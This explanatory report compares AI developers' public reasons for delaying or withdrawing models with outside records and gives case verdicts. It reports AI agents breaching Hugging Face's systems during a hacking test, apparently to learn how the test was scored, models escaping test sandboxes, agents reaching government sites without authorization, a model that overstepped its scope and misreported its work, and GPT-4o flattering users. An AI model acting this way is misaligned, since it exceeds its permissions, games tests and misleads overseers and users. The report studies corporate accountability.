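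Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The second involves more private information and covers the whole company, and the METR team's access at Anthropic seems closer to this. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider the top two levels feasible yet. Their paper, whose many co-authors include METR staff, lists a METR review among the first audits at level one. To be sure that a company's stated reason wasn't hiding another, an evaluator would need something like the fourth level.

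Protecting company secrets is an obstacle to giving evaluators more access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed no sensitive information had been exposed. An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target, and a leak could hurt all of them. This risk is a reason to limit what evaluators can take away or publish, but a much weaker reason to withhold from them when and why a company postponed a launch.

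### Four accounts of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators published accounts of the break-in, which offer a rare chance to compare a developer's report with records it did not write. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* covers the first two disclosures. METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI published longer reports on 26 August.

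| Account | Date | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | An automated intrusion with more than 17,000 actions in a matter of hours |
| OpenAI, first statement | The following week | Its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, during an internal test of hacking ability |
| METR, alongside Redwood Research | 26 August | About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack |
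| OpenAI, technical report | 26 August | The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |

The accounts agree on the main event, and Hugging Face's evidence is independent because the company detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face could confirm the attack and its approximate size. It couldn't tell from its own records what OpenAI had been testing, so it couldn't check OpenAI's explanation.

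Reports differ on how many models carried out the attacks. KQED, citing Bloomberg, reports three, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports two. METR's figure of about 700 agents doesn't contradict either, because one model can run that many agents at once. A reader who knew only that two or three models were involved would have had a poor idea of the scale until late August.

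OpenAI and METR also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI first said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking. METR, which examined the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal answer keys. The difference is modest, since both versions involve cheating on a test, and OpenAI may have written its first statement before it had read most of the records. Still, outside investigators later gave a different reason from the one OpenAI had given the public within days.

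METR was not fully independent of OpenAI in this investigation. METR's *Featured Research* calls it a partnership, and METR had to rely on OpenAI for evidence about the agents' reasoning. If OpenAI had left out some of that evidence, neither METR nor Hugging Face could easily have noticed.

OpenAI's admission is only modest evidence that it would disclose an incident nobody else had noticed. The admission went against its own interest, but Hugging Face had already published, and an investigation might have led back to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI gave better evidence the day before the admission, when it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for code. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures by then. Other companies may have had none, or may not have disclosed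 them.

### A three-month gap in Australia

An incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a better test of whether a company reports its own problems promptly. An AI developer's system gained access in June 2026, the government was not told until September, and the admission to a parliamentary hearing came in October. There was no public account of the incident in July to force disclosure, as Hugging Face's post did with OpenAI.

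The gap could mean that the developer knew in June and kept quiet, or that it found out only in September and so couldn't see what its own system was doing. Either is a serious problem, but only the first is a failure of honesty. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know when staff first noticed the access. Companies rarely volunteer such dates, but an embedded evaluator could check them.

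Disclosure at a hearing is also weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary announcement, because lawmakers can ask follow-up questions and a false answer may have legal consequences. Even an accurate self-report can come too late to help anyone judge the releases made in the meantime.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The report must give the model's release date and any general restrictions on its use, but it doesn't have to explain either.

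When a developer makes a material change to its framework, the law requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This could reduce silent revisions, but it applies only to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic keeps a separate, thinner document for that purpose, so the rule doesn't necessarily cover changes to its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can also satisfy the rule with a vague justification.

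SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk, or their compliance with their own frameworks. A company that falsely claimed to have delayed a model because it might help people make biological weapons could therefore be in breach, but one that falsely blamed a chip shortage probably wouldn't be. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which protects honest mistakes but also makes it hard to punish a company for giving a false motive. Only California's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

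Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. KQED reports that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify, because the duty mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

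In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, told Fortune that such rules might be needed but would also burden smaller competitors. This is another case where a company could have both safety and competitive reasons for the same action.

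California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by July 2026, when Fortune last covered the allegation that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. In the autumn the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. Investigators can obtain internal records that no system card contains, but an investigation isn't a finding that anyone misled the public.

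### What Europe and Illinois add

The European Union comes closest to requiring reasons for a release. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, usually before putting it on the market. The developer must explain in the report why it considers the risks acceptable, under what conditions that justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

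The reports that developers prepare under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would fill several of the gaps in system cards, but the full reports go to the regulator, and the public gets at most a summary. Developers have to explain why they went ahead with a release, so the reports would reveal little about a model that a company cancels or never offers in Europe. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the full code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

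Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it false or incomplete information, so a developer risks more by giving the Commission a false reason than by giving one in a blog post. The powers are a few months old, and there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

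Illinois will require audits of developers from 2028. Auditors can compare a company's internal records with its published claims, which could help outsiders even if the company publishes nothing new about its decisions. How much outsiders learn about why a release changed will depend on what the audits cover. An auditor who only checks that a company ran the tests in its framework could approve a launch whose date managers had fixed long before. Brundage and colleagues warn of an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud but auditors promise much less. AI audits could easily have the same problem.

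### What a company tells investors

In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. A company that does this in the United States has to publish a prospectus, and securities law treats statements there much more strictly than statements in a system card. Investors can sue if a prospectus misstates an important fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, whereas SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

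A prospectus doesn't have to explain every past release, but the US Supreme Court has ruled on when a false reason counts as a false statement of fact. *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case about what a bank's directors told shareholders before a merger, held that a statement of reasons can be a false statement of fact. A hidden motive is not enough by itself, however, and the statement must also mislead people about its subject. *Omnicare* (2015) applied the same limit to the documents companies file when they sell shares, and added that an opinion can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis.

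Suppose a prospectus says that a company delayed a model because its safeguards were inadequate. If that was true of the safeguards but managers were mainly worried about a chip shortage, investors would probably struggle to win a case about the motive alone. They would have a better case if the company had hidden the shortage, since that could affect its revenue. Securities law therefore does more to bring a chip shortage to light than to test whether safeguards were the real reason for the delay.

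Going public can also give outsiders documents that a safety report would never include. The company has to describe the main risks to its business and file its most important contracts, though it can redact parts of them. If those contracts show that it had plenty of computing power when it delayed a model, a chip shortage is a much less likely reason for the delay.

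## Stated reasons compared with other records, case by case

Outsiders can compare a company's explanation for a release change with other records, such as prospectuses, government orders, newspaper reports based on insiders' accounts, and users' experience of the model. At least one such record exists for a few well-known changes since 2025.

Each comparison leads to one of four verdicts. A stated reason is corroborated if people who didn't get their information from the company support it. It is partly corroborated if they support the facts behind it, such as a flaw in the model, but can't show that those facts led to the change. It is contradicted if their evidence shows that it was false or had no effect on the change. It is not checkable if every account goes back to the company, which doesn't imply that the company was dishonest.

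### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that limited its help with hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later Anthropic switched off both for every customer.

Anthropic gave its reason the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it had received an export-control directive in which the US government cited national security and told it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

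According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by a law firm, a US official acknowledged that the Commerce Department had issued the order. The guide describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also attributes the shutdown to the Commerce Department.

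The order covered only foreign nationals, so Anthropic did make one decision itself, to cut off Americans too. The law firm's guide suggests why that was hard to avoid. Companies had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, which a foreign employee or contractor could use without logging in to Anthropic. Anthropic would have had only hours to find out the nationality of everyone using them.

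The government's reasons for acting are less clear. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details, but that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In *AI #173*, Zvi agrees on the technical point, writing that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix some code and that the older Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses. He adds that Amazon had told the administration about the technique, and that officials complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not taken their call seriously enough.

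Anthropic said it withdrew the models because it had received an order, and an outsider can judge that explanation without settling the government's motives. If Zvi is right, irritation with Anthropic may have played a part alongside the jailbreak, and the company was also in a legal and regulatory fight with the government at the time. Anthropic's account of why the order came is only partly corroborated, and the company had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor.

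### GPT-5.6 and a request from Washington

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the US government had asked it to. It shared their details with the authorities but did not name the partners publicly.

A formal channel for such a request already existed, because President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that developers could choose to give officials access before release and work with them to select the first outside users. According to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral, the government could have a model for up to 30 days before those users got it. OpenAI's launch followed this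 pattern closely.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said this level of government oversight should not become permanent. If OpenAI had blamed the government to hide its own wish for more time, it would have had little reason to complain about the arrangement, and would have risked the White House denying that it made the request.

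Still, outsiders know of the request through OpenAI. OpenAI could in principle have refused it, but the government had just forced a competitor's newest models offline, so refusing may have looked dangerous, though OpenAI didn't say so. It described compliance as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which is as much a commercial reason as a safety one. The executive order and the form of the launch partly corroborate OpenAI's explanation, but they don't show how hard the government pushed or whether OpenAI would have launched more widely without the request.

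### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, is a harder case because Anthropic itself decided not to release it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and would be offered only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws before attackers do. By June about 200 organisations had access, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026).

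The stated reason was that the model's hacking ability made general release too dangerous. Sceptics suggested other explanations, partly because OpenAI had given a similar reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019.

The most common rival explanation is publicity. On 8 April, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) recalled doubting whether withholding GPT-2 had been meaningful. He said he believed in Anthropic's approach but found its argument for building powerful AI first a little "convenient". Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai go further, describing Anthropic's moves as part of a long effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. They cite the company's early work for the US defence establishment and the public limits on military use that earned it a reputation for responsibility. This shows that Anthropic benefits from looking careful, but it would benefit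 in the same way if the danger were real, so the evidence does little to show which explanation is right.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software developer, lists safety warnings by Anthropic and its leaders beside product launches and fundraising, and finds them repeatedly close together. The developer admits he can't prove anyone planned this. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that launches models every few weeks and raises money several times a year will have a launch or financing near almost any date. Nobody seems to have counted how often Anthropic launched or raised money without a warning nearby.

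Cloudflare's tests of Mythos Preview are some evidence that the danger wasn't mainly hype. The company, which protects a large share of the world's websites, ran the model on more than 50 of its own code repositories. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare concluded the model was a different class of tool and began rethinking how it checks and reports what such a model finds. Cloudflare got the model from Anthropic and may have wanted to keep its access, so it isn't perfectly neutral, but it had little to gain from exaggerating how many problems its own code had.

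A shortage of computing power could also explain why Anthropic offered a demanding model to only a few customers, and it may have contributed to the delay before the public release. But it can't easily account for the restrictions Anthropic imposed when it released the model to the public in June. Anthropic kept two versions with the same underlying model and reserved the one with fewer cyber safeguards for vetted partners. A company short of chips would have no reason to block particular kinds of request, and Anthropic's blocks were broad enough that, by its own account, many users complained.

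Anthropic also did some of the work its explanation implied it was waiting for. Before the June launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped it test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Any of them could have objected if this were untrue. As with GPT-4, this shows what happened during the wait, but not whether the work determined how long it lasted.

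Two other facts are less damaging to Anthropic's account than they first appear. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. That is a reason to doubt how well the restrictions worked, but a company can sincerely restrict a model and do it badly. In June, when the government was worried about Fable 5, Anthropic argued that any good public model could find the flaws its jailbroken model had found, although in April it had stressed how exceptional the model was. The two claims are compatible, because the June claim was about a single demonstration and the April claim was about the model's full ability, but each suited Anthropic at the time.

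In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Competitors did have those months to catch up. But only Anthropic knows whether the model was ready in February, and a company has reason to present its past restraint as a sacrifice. Outsiders have corroborated the model's hacking ability, and the form of the release supports the stated reason, but it remains unclear whether publicity or capacity also mattered.

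### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model, and OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope and authorization it had been given, or for how it reported its work to the user.

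Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI wants models that keep going when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra did this better than its predecessors. But a model that tries harder to get around obstacles may also get around limits that someone set on purpose.

The Journal's account, as Reuters summarised it, agrees with OpenAI's on the central point, that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. It adds that OpenAI had planned a public release for October, so the company changed course within weeks of the planned launch. Associated Press (2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. Reports differ on whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only postponed it, and the part of Jain's statement quoted in the press doesn't settle which.

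The Journal's report is stronger corroboration of OpenAI's account if its source was a researcher acting without permission than if OpenAI briefed the newspaper, because a briefing would only repeat OpenAI's account. Either way, both accounts rely on tests that OpenAI ran and hasn't published.

Outside support for the general problem is better. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach had shown OpenAI's agents going far beyond their instructions in July, and in the week before the announcement OpenAI disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorization. A more persistent model was likely to have some trouble of this sort.

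OpenAI also had other reasons to hold back that week. The announcement came a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House and a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where Altman was to speak. He had been calling for the industry to slow down, and releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have embarrassed him. These pressures mostly made the stated reason more pressing. The defect also made the model a worse product, since customers don't want an agent that oversteps and then misdescribes what it did. OpenAI could have shelved the model for safety, for quality or for both, and it might not be possible to tell which even from internal minutes.

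The explanation is also more believable than the one for GPT-2, because it includes an admission of failure and, apart from Jain's remark about persistence, little advertising. Other evidence partly supports OpenAI's reason.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI. He also announced a six-week delay at Anthropic, but press reports differed on what the company was delaying. CyberScoop reported that it was pausing the release of its latest model, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

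*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage that shows Lotz is right. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks. The model didn't exist yet, so there was nothing to release. The delay will probably push back the eventual launch, though by how much is unknown.

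The confusion is understandable because Amodei described two other changes elsewhere in the essay. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. It had also limited the use of one model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop quoted both passages and applied the six-week figure to both changes. Amodei did not say how long either change lasted and, in the passage CyberScoop quoted, did not name a model.

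Anthropic had also disclosed the pretraining delay before the essay. It did so in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks earlier, and again to Axios on 24 November, when the news site reported Anthropic employees' worries about unreleased models. The reason it gave for the delay expanded slightly over these accounts.

| Date | Where Anthropic said it | Length of the delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
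| 26 October | Prospectus for investors | More than a month | Protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft |
| 24 November | Statement to Axios | Not reported | Strengthening security |
| 30 November | Amodei's essay | At least six weeks | Mainly protecting model weights and improving alignment |

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus describes an ordinary business risk, that thieves could copy a model's weights and get for nothing what Anthropic had spent a great deal to build. In the essay, Amodei added alignment as a reason and presented the delay as an example of pacing the whole field. Lawyers may have left alignment out of the prospectus because investors cared less about it, or Anthropic may have added it later for a different audience. Either way, the security reason has better support than the alignment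 reason because Anthropic put it in a document investors can sue over.

Anthropic wrote the prospectus, so it is not independent corroboration. But the delay first appeared there in a list of risks, which was a poor place to seek publicity. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic listed it next to a warning that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

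Sceptics make a stronger point about the dates, which outsiders cannot check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original plan for November or will see pretraining start in January. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would be busy with the later stages of training anyway. In that case, its computers would have been doing the same work in those weeks whatever the policy. Another reader replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause, which is a reasonable hope but is not documentary evidence.

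A chip shortage is another possible explanation. According to Zvi, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so money was not the constraint, but it had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power and he expected it to need more. This doesn't show that there was a shortage in November, but a shortage would produce exactly the schedule that Amodei described.

Any harm the delay has done to Anthropic is also hard to see so far. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of the essay's effect because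 index funds also had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. The harm would appear only next year, if a competitor overtakes Anthropic during the gap.

Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. Readers had some reason to ask, because incidents had led to other pauses that year. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, and that it had then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments. A company would want to deny a link whether or not there was one, but this denial is specific, and Anthropic's own records could disprove it. A false denial could also end in court now that Anthropic has public shareholders.

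METR might eventually settle whether a November start was ever in the schedule. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, so staff could have told them. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that companies are giving such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. A training schedule is arguably a trade secret, though Anthropic has now published the two relevant dates.

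Outsiders can't check the stated reason for the pretraining delay until someone outside the company confirms the November date. They can't check the reasons for the paused releases either, because they don't even know which models Anthropic held back. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and links to Amodei's own post on X as support.

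### Meta's Avocado and Muse

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed a model code-named Avocado because it performed poorly. In September, according to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If these were the same delay, the Times report would cast doubt on Zuckerberg's explanation.

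Meta's March delay of its Avocado model is well documented. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests*, three people familiar with the matter told the Times that Avocado had fallen behind the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing, and that Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini. Rajan, Nair and Paul, reporting for Reuters, cited their own source, who put Avocado's performance between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and gave that as the cause of the delay. The launch would move from March to May or June.

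Meta gave no reason in March, so there was no explanation to compare with the reports. A spokesperson repeated Zuckerberg's January statement that the next model would be good and would show how fast the company was improving.

The dates suggest that Zuckerberg was talking about something else in September. Meta released the first model in its Muse family, Muse Spark, on 8 April, and an open-weight one, Muse Glimmer, in August. Muse Spark may well have been Avocado under its public name, in which case it came out earlier than the March reports had predicted. Zuckerberg made his remark days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A recent delay would have been a more natural example of his company's caution than a spring launch that ended up only a few weeks late.

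The inference that Zuckerberg did not mean the spring launch could be wrong. If he did mean it, his explanation would conflict with what four anonymous sources said at the time. Even then, the model could have been both weak and unsafe, and either problem could have been enough to delay it. On the present evidence there is no contradiction. Outsiders can't check Zuckerberg's reason for the Muse delay because they don't know which model he meant or when Meta had planned to release it.

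Avocado is also the only case here in which insiders gave a plainly commercial reason and the company did not claim to be acting for safety. Meta's silence is a small piece of evidence that companies don't always cite safety when the real reason is commercial. But it dates from March, before Altman and Amodei had made slowing down respectable, and a company with a weak model may find safety a more attractive excuse now.

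### The flattering GPT-4o update

The last case involves an admission by OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version praised users excessively. People posted screenshots of it applauding absurd business ideas and reckless decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback, and a longer one on 2 May. OpenAI rewards a model for good answers during training, and for this update it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

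OpenAI then described its decision to launch. The automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It launched because users seemed to like the model, and called this "the wrong call".

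Two separate records support this account. Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery, so the reason for the withdrawal was public before OpenAI gave it. The testers' doubts were not public, but OpenAI's admission matches what the New York Times reported in November 2025, citing OpenAI employees: the team responsible for the model's tone had thought the new version too eager to please, and the company had released it because it did well on measures of user engagement.

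The Times's account is a little harsher on OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag flattery and were more worried about tone and style, but the Times reported that staff had set up a channel on the company's internal messaging system to discuss flattery. OpenAI also described positive signals from users, while the Times reported that those users were more likely to come back the next day, which is closer to a business measure. In both cases OpenAI's version makes the company look better, but the differences are small and don't change the main story.

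The admission about the testers is OpenAI's most informative disclosure, because nobody outside had asked about them. Public ridicule had already forced an explanation of the flattery, as Hugging Face's post later forced one of the breach, but OpenAI could have blamed the reward alone and said nothing about the launch decision.

Ridicule could also explain why OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly. The update harmed both users and OpenAI's reputation, and OpenAI would have wanted to withdraw it for either reason. Other records corroborate OpenAI's account of the flaw and the launch decision, but nobody can say whether it would have acted within three days if the flattery had been just as harmful but harder to ridicule.

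### What the cases have in common, and how they were picked

Outsiders could fully confirm a reason only when the cause was visible from outside the company. The government could confirm its own order, and millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery. If the cause was an internal judgement, other sources could at best confirm that the problem existed. Cloudflare could confirm that Mythos Preview was a powerful tool for finding flaws, but not why Anthropic restricted it.

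Outside records mostly added details the companies had left out and seldom overturned their explanations. The Wall Street Journal reported the planned date for GPT-6.1 Astra, the New York Times reported the engagement figures for GPT-4o, and the prospectus gave a narrower reason for Anthropic's delay than the essay did. In the two cases where a contradiction seemed possible, the six-week delay and Muse, the apparent conflict came from press reports that had, or probably had, treated separate events as one.

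None of the verdicts is "contradicted", but this is weak evidence that the stated reasons are true. Six of the reasons concern a company's own decisions. If, for illustration, a third of such explanations were false and outsiders exposed a quarter of the false ones, the chance of finding no contradiction among six would still be about 59%. Exposure also takes time. Mira Murati's account of a false statement about a safety review reached a jury more than two years after the event, and most of the cases here are only months old.

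The choice of cases limits the comparison further. All are famous, so reporters had already looked into them, and the companies may have explained them more carefully because they expected scrutiny. They involve only three companies, and all but one date from 2026, when governments, employees and executives were all pressing for caution. The list leaves out releases that a company quietly moved by a month, with a vague explanation or none, and commercial reasons may be most common there. Avocado is included only because people leaked it. The verdicts therefore show how far outsiders could check the stated reasons in these cases, not how often companies misstate them.

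| Case | What changed | Stated reason and date | Best independent record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdrew both for all customers, 12 June 2026 | Export-control order (12 June) | A US official's confirmation of the order | Corroborated |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited the launch to vetted partners, June 2026 | Request from the US government (26 June) | Executive order of 2 June, which set up a channel for such requests | Partly corroborated |
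| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations | Hacking ability (April 2026) | Cloudflare's trial on its own code | Partly corroborated |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved a release planned for October 2026 | Model did not reliably stay within its scope (28 September) | Wall Street Journal report the same day; earlier incidents with OpenAI's agents | Partly corroborated |
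| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining moved from November 2026 to January 2027 | Theft of model weights (26 October); alignment added 30 November | None outside Anthropic; the prospectus carries legal risk | Not checkable |
| Other Anthropic models | General release paused, one model limited internally | Weak misuse classifiers; further testing and monitoring (30 November 2026) | None | Not checkable |
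| Meta's Avocado | Launch moved from March to at least May 2026 | None given | Three sources for the New York Times and one for Reuters, who cited weak performance | Not checkable, since Meta gave no reason |
| Meta's Muse | Launch delayed, date and model unclear | Safety and security (September 2026) | None | Not checkable |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI withdrew it, from 28 April 2025 | Excessive flattery (29 April); testers' doubts overridden (2 May) | Users' screenshots; employees' accounts in the New York Times | Corroborated |
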